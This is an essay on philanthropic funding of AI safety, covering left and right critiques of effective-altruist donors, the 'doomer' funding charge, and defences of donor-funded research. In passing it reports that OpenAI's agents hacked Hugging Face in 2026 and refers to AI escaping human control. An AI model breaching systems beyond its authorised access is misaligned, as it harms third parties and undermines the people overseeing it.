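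Both of her arguments rest on an objection to how effective altruists reason. Leiter Reports (2021) quotes an earlier passage in which she describes the charge that the movement's methods have a "measurability bias", meaning they detect the short-term effects of single actions better than the effects of coordinated efforts to change society. In 2023 she went further, arguing that people who assess well-being from a detached point of view cannot recognize injustices that make sense only in light of their history. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer had already replied that nothing prevents effective altruists from evaluating social movements or using qualitative evidence.

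*Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023) turns that reply into a dilemma. If the total evidence suggests that working for systemic change would do more good than safer options, effective altruists have a reason to do it, and if it doesn't, critics have no basis for calling it the better choice. This works against the claim that effective altruist principles rule out systemic change, but people with good principles can still overlook evidence. *my new article on ea and the systemic change objection*, written by a socialist, accuses effective altruists of doing so, after conceding that many earlier arguments from the left were "a bit weak and unfair". This version of the objection is better because evidence could settle it. A critic would have to show, for instance, that a campaign for public ownership of AI companies would prevent more harm than the same money spent on safety research.

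### What the money has bought

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into these movements, and that this motivated much of the work on AGI. They name Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, along with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Marc Andreessen.

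AI safety grants cannot account for a total that large, since even Coefficient's lifetime giving to all causes falls well short of it. A total in the tens of billions would probably have to include investments in companies, or pledges such as the $30 billion to $46 billion that effective altruists estimated for their movement in 2021 and 2022. The list also combines people with opposing aims, such as Andreessen, who wrote a manifesto celebrating technological progress, and Moskovitz, who funds research on its dangers. The total is therefore little help in judging the effects of AI safety funding.

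Torres's own explanation of the race to build AGI also does not fit well with step 1. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), published in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres says the profit motive is half of the explanation or less. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had moved in TESCREAL circles before they started the company, and Google saw a chance to make money only later. If ideas mattered this much, the donors' economic interests explain less of what happened.

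Other speakers in the same interview describe smaller, more plausible effects. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied the growth of the AI safety community. She says the FTX Future Fund sometimes paid to free computer science professors from a semester's teaching to do safety research, and that they saw the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, says effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asks what other views might be heard there without them. Professors' time and positions in congressional offices are both limited, so the money could well have displaced other work or views, though neither speaker measures how much.

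Loi and colleagues cite the case of Max Katz, whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The placement is good evidence of access, but it does not show what Katz advised or whether Heinrich would have acted differently without him.

### Whether the donors caused the technical focus

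Critics often switch between saying that donors want AI safety to focus on technical fixes and saying that donors' money causes that focus. AI safety might also have been a technical field without these donors. Each explanation requires different evidence.

Showing that donors intend to keep redistribution off the agenda would require evidence such as internal messages, grant conditions, or testimony that a funder rejected a good proposal because it threatened the owners of AI companies. None of the critics above offers such evidence, and Thorstad and Crary don't allege this intent. There is some evidence against it. David Mathers, a commenter on Jacobine's post, points out that Open Philanthropy funded work against mass incarceration and left-leaning economic policy when other effective altruists took little interest in either. He guesses that Moskovitz and Tuna's money has pulled the movement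 to the left on several issues. Surveys of donors' political views can provide a broader test of whether donors oppose redistribution.

Donors can also favor technical work without intending to. They fund people they find convincing, and applicants learn what to propose. Evidence for this could come from comparing accepted and rejected proposals, from changes in researchers' topics after they took a grant, or from accounts like Cremer's of fearing funders. Grant data can show part of the pattern, but not the proposals that Coefficient turned down. Coefficient's staff now recruit founders themselves, so they could recruit someone to work on the ownership of AI if they thought it important. This weakens the possible defense that few people send in good proposals on the subject.

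The remaining possibility is that researchers chose the technical focus themselves. Computer scientists tend to study what they know, and by Crary's account the ideas behind longtermism were circulating on transhumanist mailing lists in the 1990s. The best test would be AI safety work that private donors had never influenced. The British government's AI Security Institute launched an international program in 2025 that also funds technical alignment research, which suggests public money would go to similar projects. But philanthropists contribute to that program, and donors had already spent a decade building the field it draws on.

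Selection is the most plausible of the three explanations, partly because it requires the fewest assumptions about anyone's motives. It could easily have strengthened a preference researchers already had, but it is still unclear how much difference it made.

### Replies from the donors' defenders

Chappell, also a philosopher, answered Thorstad in the comments on Jacobine's post. He complained that critics take anti-capitalist politics for granted and then look for psychological reasons why others don't share them. He wrote that anyone can argue this way, and that one could equally say Thorstad, as a humanities professor, is under social pressure to think badly of billionaires. Chappell wants critics to name the policies they favor and give evidence for them before accusing anyone of bias.

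He is right that a person's motives cannot refute an argument, but donors also make decisions, and outsiders can't always see the reasons for them. A commenter called Jason argues that a chess player's interests hardly matter, because anyone can judge the moves from the board, while conflicts of interest matter a great deal when a politician votes on the basis of classified information. Jason places billionaire philanthropy somewhere between the two. He is not much persuaded that Moskovitz and Tuna are biased, but he finds the concern stronger for billionaires as a class, and says he would also distrust a system in which professors controlled much of the money. His argument has become stronger as Coefficient has published less of its reasoning.

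Another reply is that losing control of AI would harm everyone, because a system that escaped human control could kill or disempower people in an equal society as easily as in an unequal one. Taxing Anthropic's shareholders, or giving their shares to the public, would not by itself make the company's models safer. Someone would still have to do the technical research, so treating it as a mere distraction from politics is a mistake.

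However, ownership affects how hard companies race and who can order them to stop. Public ownership would not guarantee caution, since governments raced to build nuclear weapons. If the technical research succeeds, AI systems will do what the people in charge of them want, so it will matter even more who those people are and whether anyone can remove them.

Defenders can also point out that safety donors support regulation, which is a political remedy. A law that lets a government block a dangerous model takes power away from the company that built it. The congressional fellowships that critics cite also show that donors spend heavily on politics, so these donors can't see AI only as a technical problem.

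Crary would probably not accept this reply. In discussing climate change, she counts internationally coordinated emissions cuts among the strategies that stay within existing economic arrangements. By that standard hardly any regulation of AI would satisfy her, and her disagreement with the donors is largely about capitalism. Cremer and Kemp's objection is harder to answer, because a small circle of experts and donors can write laws as well as research agendas. Cremer and Kemp want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking, through surveys and organized deliberation, and a donor could pay for that without taking a position on capitalism.

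## The argument that donors manufactured the fear of AI

People who want less regulation accuse the same donors of making the public too afraid of AI. They say a small circle of rich effective altruists paid for institutes, journalism and lobbying until a fringe worry looked like a consensus. For example, a voter might read a think tank's warning about AI, see a newspaper repeat it and then hear a senator do the same. The voter may think these are three independent sources, even though the same donors helped pay for the researcher, the reporter and the senator's adviser.

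### From David Sacks to the White House

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, gave the argument its best-known name, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on this $1 billion complex, which he said billionaires such as Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had funded. His evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had documented hundreds of groups that favor strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and called the movement "a top down one". Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view.

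The attacks became much louder in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could cause human extinction. Attention to the risk surged, and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as "a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

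A week later, a memo by a Trump political adviser circulated in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*). The adviser counted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who built the movement's network, and noted that his sister Daniela, the company's president, is married to Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. Both Amodeis deny being effective altruists. In October, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death" (Olson 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

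Much of this material is meant to show that effective altruists have strange values. The memo's author complains, for example, that they put shrimp before families. Even if that were true, it would have no bearing on whether donors created the fear of AI.

The Tarbell journalism fellowship is more relevant evidence. It pays reporters to cover AI inside newsrooms such as NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian for up to two years, according to The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account of the program. The Dossier infers that such money explains why the press covers AI "like a horror film", but a list of placements can't establish that. That would require comparing the fellows' stories with those of their colleagues, or a newsroom's coverage before and after a fellow arrived.

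The critics have a better case in Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against the AI industry. Allen, who helped create the group, told Transformer in *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* that he had discussed the idea with two leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a research and lobbying nonprofit. Humans First was therefore not an entirely spontaneous revolt on the right. However, Allen was not simply repeating the center's views, since he thought its warnings were exaggerated, though compelling enough to build a movement on.

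### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map of the movement's funding and put the total at $2.879 billion. She had already described Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, as "by far" the largest donor. That total is believable, since Coefficient's AI safety commitments for 2024 and 2025 and its projection for 2026 would make up over half of it.

But the map adds projections to past grants. About two-thirds of Coefficient's $1.5 billion for these three years is a projection for 2026, so most of it could not have caused the distrust that Sacks complained about in 2025.

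Such totals can change greatly depending on how the Future of Life Institute is counted. In an earlier post on X, preserved in a link collection called *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt added $665 million for the institute to two summaries of the movement's funding, correcting them from $500 million and $883 million to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute had valued Buterin's gift of Shiba Inu coins at $665 million, so this one gift made up more than half of the lower corrected total. Her 2026 map lists $486.2 million for the institute's network.

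Sacks's charge also depends on what the money bought. Weiss-Blatt's 2025 map covered everything from university labs to blogs. A grant to train software engineers or test a model's behavior belongs in a total for AI safety, but it does little to alarm the public. To measure a propaganda campaign, she would have to separate out the money for advertising, journalism, advocacy and lobbying. She would also need to know what the industry spends to promote AI, which a total for safety donors leaves out. The sum is not unusual for a cause, either. Coefficient Giving puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 alone, three to five times her total for AI.

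The conservative Bull Moose Project counts $5.9 billion spent by the donors and another $37.8 billion pledged, but this larger count is less useful. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, quotes the New York Post's summary of these figures and calls it deceptive. According to that summary, only about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the money spent, went to political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organizations. The $5.9 billion is close to what Coefficient has given to all its causes since it began, so most of it probably went to grants unrelated to AI.

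### How this charge differs from the left's

Critics on the left point to the same donors and some of the same sums. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy as a sign of how heavily resources favor attention to the danger of superintelligence. Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (*The New Republic*, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Torres's *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) warns that Anthropic's stock market listing will bring the movement billions more.

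The two camps disagree about what harm AI safety does. Sacks and his allies say it holds back American growth and could give China the lead in AI. The left says it does not challenge the industry's owners or their power.

The criticisms from the right and the left can both be correct because they are about different things. A law that delayed every new model by a year, for example, would slow the industry without changing who owns it. The donors also fund different kinds of work. Roytburg notes that some groups in the movement campaign for a pause, while Open Philanthropy has favored technical research, including work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The right's criticism could apply to the campaigners and the left's to the technical grants.

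The donor plot is harder to reconcile with Sacks's October 2025 accusation that Anthropic was engaged in "regulatory capture", meaning that it was shaping regulation for its own benefit. Ahmed (2026), writing from outside the Trump camp, makes a similar charge in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, saying that AI firms use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. If strict rules favor the largest companies, those companies have their own reason to spread fear, and donors are a less important part of the explanation. Such rules could still slow the whole industry, but a critic who says that a particular bill would both cripple Anthropic and entrench it needs to explain how.

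### Did the money cause the fear?

Donors funded many of the organizations that warn about AI. The claim that donors manufactured the fear is stronger, because it means that the fear would be much weaker without their money.

Fear of AI long predates donors' funding of AI safety. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, as prominent voices warning of catastrophe. Hinton built his career at the University of Toronto and Google, without relying on AI safety donors. Bengio is a weaker example of independence from donors because LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025, took money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, though he had been issuing warnings since 2023.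 Donors could still have influenced either scientist indirectly, since someone who never took a grant may have been convinced by an argument in the work of someone who did.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk from AI alongside nuclear war. The Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* stresses that donors funded the center and also acknowledges that hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the statement. The donors helped collect and publicize those opinions, which could make agreement look wider than it was, but this doesn't explain why so many people in the field were willing to sign.

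As evidence that donors changed public opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But China also differs from the United States in its press, politics and recent economic growth. A fairer test would compare the United States with other rich democracies where these donors have spent little.

Pollsters also have to distinguish between kinds of fear. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talked about. The industry seems to have read the public the same way, since the advertisements that the nonprofit arm of its super PAC ran in late 2025 promised to protect children, jobs and intellectual property (Semafor, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan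 populist fury*). *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers a study of 3,467 British adults in which extinction was the AI harm least likely to move people to act. If donors set out to create a mass movement against extinction, their spending achieved little.

By September 2026, though, many Americans had come to believe in the danger. In a Politico poll, 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Few of them are likely to have met an effective altruist, but they may have got the idea from articles or politicians that the movement had influenced. Forlini adds that public hostility to AI seemed to grow after the White House began its attacks, which would be odd if the fear depended on people not knowing who had paid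 to spread it.

The timing of the surge is more informative. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) writes that people had raised the alarm for years without reaching far beyond their own community. Lambert thinks two things had changed by 2026: AI had made startling advances, and OpenAI's agents had caused a serious incident by breaching Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coxon's resignation then gave the public a simple story. People also learned that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

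In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel disputes the idea that Coxon's post was spontaneous. He says Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before working at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the movement's network helped turn the resignation into a media campaign. He does not doubt that Coxon's fear is sincere. But even if Goertzel is right about the campaign, the network had used this kind of publicity for years without getting similar results, so the events that made the public listen are a better explanation for the timing. Donors probably made the fear spread faster once it caught on, by supporting people who had arguments and policies ready.

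### What the source of the money shows

Adelstein also replied to Sacks that rich people's belief in a risk is no argument against it. This is correct, but the funding still affects how much weight to give agreement among the people warning about AI.

Suppose ten institutes warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Each had an 80% chance of giving that warning if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't. If the institutes judged independently, each warning doubles the odds that the danger is real, so ten warnings multiply the odds by 1,024. Now suppose a donor funds only institutes that already believe in the danger. All ten would give the warning whether or not it was true, so their agreement doesn't change the odds.

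AI safety falls somewhere between these extremes. Its institutes share donors and often ideas, so counting them exaggerates the strength of the consensus. But even if their agreement is no evidence at all, ignoring it only returns the odds that AI is dangerous to what they were before. To push the odds lower, Sacks or Weiss-Blatt would need evidence about AI itself, such as a reason to think that people will be able to control very capable systems.

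Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on Coefficient's money, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That is a reason to check Redwood's interpretation against the logs and against accounts from people with other funders, but not to doubt that the breach happened.

The same reasoning applies to the people making the charge. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Sacks and others on the White House's AI team came from wealthy tech circles. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X and found that attacks on AI safety spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many came from accounts with ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry-backed political groups. Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded too, and Curi's *AI safety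 money floods into political races* (2026) reports that the safety side also spends on elections.

Johnston looked for accounts promoting the backlash, so his sample can't establish how much of the overall criticism the industry drives. Some of the most active accounts had no known industry ties, and a few belonged to people on the left who regard the fear of AI as industry hype.

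## The defense of donor-funded AI safety

The best argument for letting rich donors fund AI safety comes from Reich, even though he calls big philanthropy plutocratic. His "discovery argument" in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society* is that foundations can earn a place in a democracy by running social experiments over many years.

Nobody knows in advance which policies will work, so a democracy has to keep trying new ones. Experiments often fail, and elected officials avoid them because voters want results before the next election. Companies avoid them if they are unlikely to make money. A foundation answers to neither voters nor shareholders. Reich objects to this lack of accountability elsewhere, but it is useful here because it lets a foundation support an unlikely idea for 20 years and survive if the idea fails. If the idea succeeds, the government can adopt it and pay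 for it.

*Philanthropy as Democracy Enhancement* (2021), an NCFP guide for donors by Reich and three co-authors, gives three examples of donor-funded projects. Andrew Carnegie paid for local libraries, which later became an ordinary government service. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation supported the pilot projects that led to the 911 emergency number. In a more recent experiment, donors gave 125 residents of Stockton, California, $500 a month for 18 months, and researchers compared them with a control group that got nothing.

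Saunders-Hastings agrees that a democracy needs experiments but asks why the rich should choose them. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, she suggests reducing the tax breaks for foundations and spending the money on a public contest in which anyone could propose a project and a jury or lottery would pick the winners. Reich replies in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that public bodies such as the National Science Foundation already do something similar, and that politicians interfere with them. The Senate had recently voted to end nearly all of the agency's funding for political science. He adds that foundations can experiment at a lower cost to the government because most of their money is private.

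Political interference is a serious worry for AI safety, now that the president has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. A research program that needed White House support could suddenly lose it. But this is only a reason to keep some of the money out of politicians' control. A protected public endowment run by a jury, whose members would not have to be billionaires, would also be hard for a president to control.

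### Whether AI safety meets Reich's conditions

Reich's argument covers only donors who meet certain conditions. According to the guide, donors should learn the field, listen to experts and the people affected, share their findings even if the experiment fails, and plan for someone else to take over whatever works. The handover is the most important condition because it gives the public a say in a program that, until then, is only a private trial of something the public might support.

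AI safety easily meets the requirement for risk and patience. Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release, and Berger recalls in Coefficient Giving's annual letter that the grants felt "highly speculative".

The field is harder to treat as an experiment because, unlike the Stockton researchers, who had a control group, nobody can compare this world with one in which donors ignored AI. Researchers can test narrower questions, such as whether a method detects hidden behavior in a model. Coefficient could also help outsiders learn from its failures, but it now lists most grants without explaining them.

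So far, the handover to government has involved people more than programs. Berger told Smith that experts trained with donors' money could later work for regulators. He said MATS alumni already make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some government institutes. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior member of Coefficient's AI staff, gives a few dozen people who worked quietly for years much of the credit for government measures such as the network of national AI safety institutes and the export controls on advanced chips. He doesn't say how many of them were paid by donors. If donors did pay for much of this work, Reich would count it in their favor, because he thinks policy ideas fit the discovery argument once citizens and officials approve of them.

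Berger also says the government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Donors may be making this harder. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan for higher salaries so they can compete for talent, and a public institute that can't match those salaries may lose staff to these grantees.

Coefficient's housing grants are a clearer example of a handover. In the 2010s it paid small groups to campaign for looser zoning rules, when hardly anyone was organizing around the issue. Its grantees fought for SB 79, which California has since passed to allow more homes to be built. Voters who dislike the new buildings can now remove the legislators responsible.

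Reich does not claim that foundations usually live up to his argument. In the Boston Review exchange, he asked whether they really provide discovery and answered, "I don't know". Later, in a reply to reviewers of his book, he agreed with a historian's criticism that his theory can't settle particular cases without a close look at the facts.

### Berger's case for philanthropy

In September 2026 Berger gave Smith a shorter defense that doesn't depend on governments taking over. He calls the causes that suit philanthropy "non-majoritarian", because most voters don't back them, and adds that they have no clear market behind them. Coefficient's work for farm animals is an example, since the animals can't vote or buy anything. So is its work on global health, because people in poor countries can't vote in American elections.

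AI safety was also a cause of this kind in 2015, but it may no longer be one. In the Politico poll of September 2026, most Americans saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity. Berger could reply that worried voters may still care more about prices or health care, and that a poll doesn't pay for research. This is true, but then the problem is that government is slow to act on a widespread concern, and donors can no longer justify their role by saying the majority doesn't care.

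Berger argues that government is slow and that donors should pay for technical expertise and other public goods "before the government is ready to regulate". This is his best argument, because AI can change a great deal in the time it takes to pass a law. But donors can also make expensive mistakes quickly. Coefficient has reduced the number of people who must approve a typical grant while making much larger grants. Most of its grants over $20 million against global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It has good reasons to hurry if dangerous AI is only a few years away, but fewer people now have a chance to stop a bad grant.

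He also argues that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies "regulating themselves". A company that tests its own model has a financial reason to find it safe, and an outside group with other funding doesn't. But donors can't regulate companies either. Their grantees can publish a worrying result, but they need a company's permission to see its internal records and can't stop it from releasing a model.

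Berger says he doesn't spend more on American democracy because it is less neglected than problems in countries with less civil society. This argument is weaker. It makes sense if the only question is where one more dollar would do the most good. But his plans for AI safety, like Reich's discovery argument, depend on a government that will eventually be able to regulate AI. If American institutions stop working, the donors will have nobody in Washington to hand the work to, however much other people are already spending to prevent that.

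### The record of the early grants

Berger says the progress of AI makes Coefficient's early grants look "quite prescient". He is fairly credible on this because he used to doubt that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. For years he expected progress to slow down, but it kept going.

Smith introduces the interview with a recent example of what Coefficient's funding has produced. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two outside organizations to analyze the breach: Redwood, which Coefficient helped to start, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26. The investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. Outsiders could not have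 built the expertise for this investigation in the few weeks after the breach, so someone had to fund it years earlier.

The investigators had closer ties to the donors than to OpenAI. Cotra was one of Coefficient's longest-serving AI strategists until she left in 2025, and Greenblatt's employer depends on Coefficient's grants. Rules against taking money from AI companies can protect evaluators from pressure by those companies, but not by a donor. The same small network funded much of the research on dangerous AI and then supplied the people who judged a dangerous incident. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and Coefficient had no obvious interest in protecting OpenAI. OpenAI also decided whom to invite, while a public investigator with legal powers would not have needed an invitation.

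Open Philanthropy correctly predicted that AI would become powerful and dangerous sooner than most people expected, but that doesn't show that its grants have made AI safer. The growth of MATS from five fellows to cohorts of around 100 shows that the grants paid for training, but some of the people trained now work for the companies whose models cause the concern. They may make those models safer or mainly help the companies release them sooner.

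Some grants look worse in hindsight. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million in 2017, and nine years later OpenAI's agents carried out the attack that Redwood helped investigate. The grant may have had little to do with what OpenAI became, but Coefficient should answer for that support if it takes credit for Redwood's success.

Much of the other spending is too recent to judge. Coefficient's giving for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Berger explains that more capable models had made safety experiments easier, and that the main obstacle was now a shortage of money and talent rather than a lack of useful research approaches. By his account, then, the field had spent much of its first decade looking for approaches that worked. Reich expects this of risky research, but it makes the early grants look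 more like preparation than a proven success.

### How independent the staff and grantees are

Defenders also deny that Moskovitz and Tuna run the field through their money. They say that expert staff choose the grants and that recipients can choose their own research questions, publish their findings and criticize the funder without losing support.

Tuna's account of her own views supports the claim about staff. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she recalls that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that she didn't fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI. She trusted their judgment and let them act on it early. "That's what I think philanthropy is for", she says. If she had followed her own instincts, AI safety would probably have received less money.

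Her trust gives the staff more power, but it doesn't make grantees more independent of them. The grantmakers who reshape proposals are also few, since Coefficient routinely hires fewer people than it planned, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Herbert Sandler, who launched the investigative news organization ProPublica with Marion Sandler, kept a much greater distance, asking not to be told about its stories before they were published.

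In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), posted that November, Muehlhauser tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy. He wrote that it turned down most proposals, often because another funder suited them better, and that most outsiders who guessed at its reasons got them wrong. He said its AI staff spent almost no time promoting particular policies. They mostly paid to train people and produce basic knowledge, and some of their grantees campaigned for nearly opposite policies. By his account, Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic premises, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. He also wanted several more donors as large as Good Ventures to enter the field, and Open Philanthropy was still calling for more philanthropic money a year later.

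This is good evidence that the staff did not demand agreement about AI, but weaker evidence that grantees felt free to criticize the people funding them. When some readers doubted how often grantees criticized AI companies, Muehlhauser posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected. The list mistakenly included journalists at Future Perfect, a section of Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected it. Even an accurate list would not have shown that grantees felt free to criticize their funder, because Muehlhauser himself thinks the companies are creating enormous risks, so grantees who attack them are agreeing with their funder. A better test would be whether a group that publicly attacked Moskovitz or Good Ventures then had its grant renewed. One commenter suspected that a group could lose its grant over such criticism, but said this was only a best guess.

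The donors' preferences did limit the staff in one case. In the same discussion, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. His team thought work with conservatives was especially urgent, so it recommended such projects to some of the more than 20 other philanthropists it advised. The commenter argued that people had less reason to start such projects if the largest donor had already ruled them out. Muehlhauser answered that his team had consistently found money for them and that good proposals were scarcer than funding. He had also written that the other funders declined most of his team's recommendations, but that the recommendations often led to a grant in the end.

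The two also argued about how much the other funders mattered. The commenter said Good Ventures accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser said this was wrong. The share was roughly four-fifths in 2025, according to Coefficient's figures. That is some progress toward having several large funders, as Muehlhauser wanted, but a project that Good Ventures rejects still has far less money available to it.

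### When a donor should step back

The discovery argument can justify a donor's decision to start work that nobody else will fund, but it gives much less support for the donor's continued control of that work once the public has recognized the problem.

The political theorist Eric Beerbohm raises this difficulty in Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*. Foundations that are good at providing something the public needs may displace the government that ought to provide it, and the danger grows if they continue indefinitely. He doubts that citizens have the right to leave every public good to a private body, however reliable it is. He allows that this objection is harder to apply when most citizens don't yet see that they need the good. That was true of AI safety in 2015, but it is hard to say so after the autumn of 2026. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some followers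 of Immanuel Kant similarly think philanthropy may temporarily repair the failures of unjust institutions but should never try to replace them.

A founding donor can become less important to a project without abandoning it, as happened at ProPublica. The Sandlers provided 93% of ProPublica's money in its first year but less than 10% by 2019, according to NCFP's guide. Good Ventures' share of Coefficient's money has fallen much less, and the sums have grown so fast that the couple behind Good Ventures probably have more influence over AI safety now than when the field was obscure.

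Tuna and Moskovitz accept that their giving should end. Tuna told Stanford PACS that they are approaching a rate of giving that would spend down their wealth, which partly meets Beerbohm's demand for a time limit. But they built Coefficient to serve other donors too, so its staff could keep choosing AI safety grants long after the couple's money is gone.

Defenders have a good argument against the donors leaving now. Governments are not ready to replace them, and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund showed how much damage a sudden loss of money can do. This is a reason for the donors to keep giving, but they could do so while making fewer of the decisions. They could give established groups long-term, unrestricted grants, contribute to public research programs whose own staff pick the projects, or let a jury of the kind Saunders-Hastings proposes award part of the budget.

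In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries deal with cuts in foreign aid, partly by moving essential health services onto those countries' own budgets, according to its announcement. Its post that month on expanding AI safety work contains no similar plan for a handover to public funding. Coefficient Giving expects much more philanthropic money to arrive and wants its grantees to be large enough to use it. Other rich donors would then pay more of the cost of AI safety, but the public would have no more say than before.

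## What technology founders and donors believe about politics

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) reports that technology founders supported redistribution but were much more hostile to regulation than other Democrats. Surveys of founders suggest that critics who say donors steer AI safety away from redistribution are about half right when they assume, as they often do, that people who got rich from technology don't want it. Thorstad's claim that philanthropists have conservative biases is one version of this assumption.

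### The 2017 survey of founders

In late February 2017, Broockman and colleagues tried to survey 4,245 founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They got 691 replies, a response rate of 16%, and analyzed the 603 from US citizens and residents. Most were millionaires, and the typical respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 campaign donors and 1,636 members of the public in the same week.

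Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% Donald Trump. The founders were about as liberal as Democratic donors on redistribution. Eighty-three percent wanted higher taxes on incomes over $1 million, and 76% on incomes over $250,000. Eighty-two percent supported universal health care, even if it meant raising taxes. Fifty-nine percent wanted more federal spending on the poor, and only 6% wanted less.

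They were not libertarians either. Only 24% said they would like to live in a society where the government provides defense and police and nothing else, compared with 44% of ordinary Democrats. That question came from a 2013 study of wealthy Americans by the political scientists Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright. In their sample of 83 rich people around Chicago, 17% thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the general public. "Heavy taxes" is stronger wording than any in the founders' survey, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But the difference is large enough to suggest that critics shouldn't infer founders' views from those of rich people in general.

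The founders' views on regulation were closest to those of Republican donors. Of the founders, 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers and that the government should make it easier. While 74% thought labor unions had too much influence, only 18% of Democratic donors wanted unions to lose influence. Most founders (70%) also opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis.

Broockman and colleagues also asked people to choose among four combinations of views on whether the government should tightly regulate business and whether it should tax the wealthy to fund social programs.

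| Group | Regulate and redistribute | Redistribute only | Regulate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 18% | 60% | 3% | 19% |
| Democratic donors | 63% | 35% | 1% | 2% |
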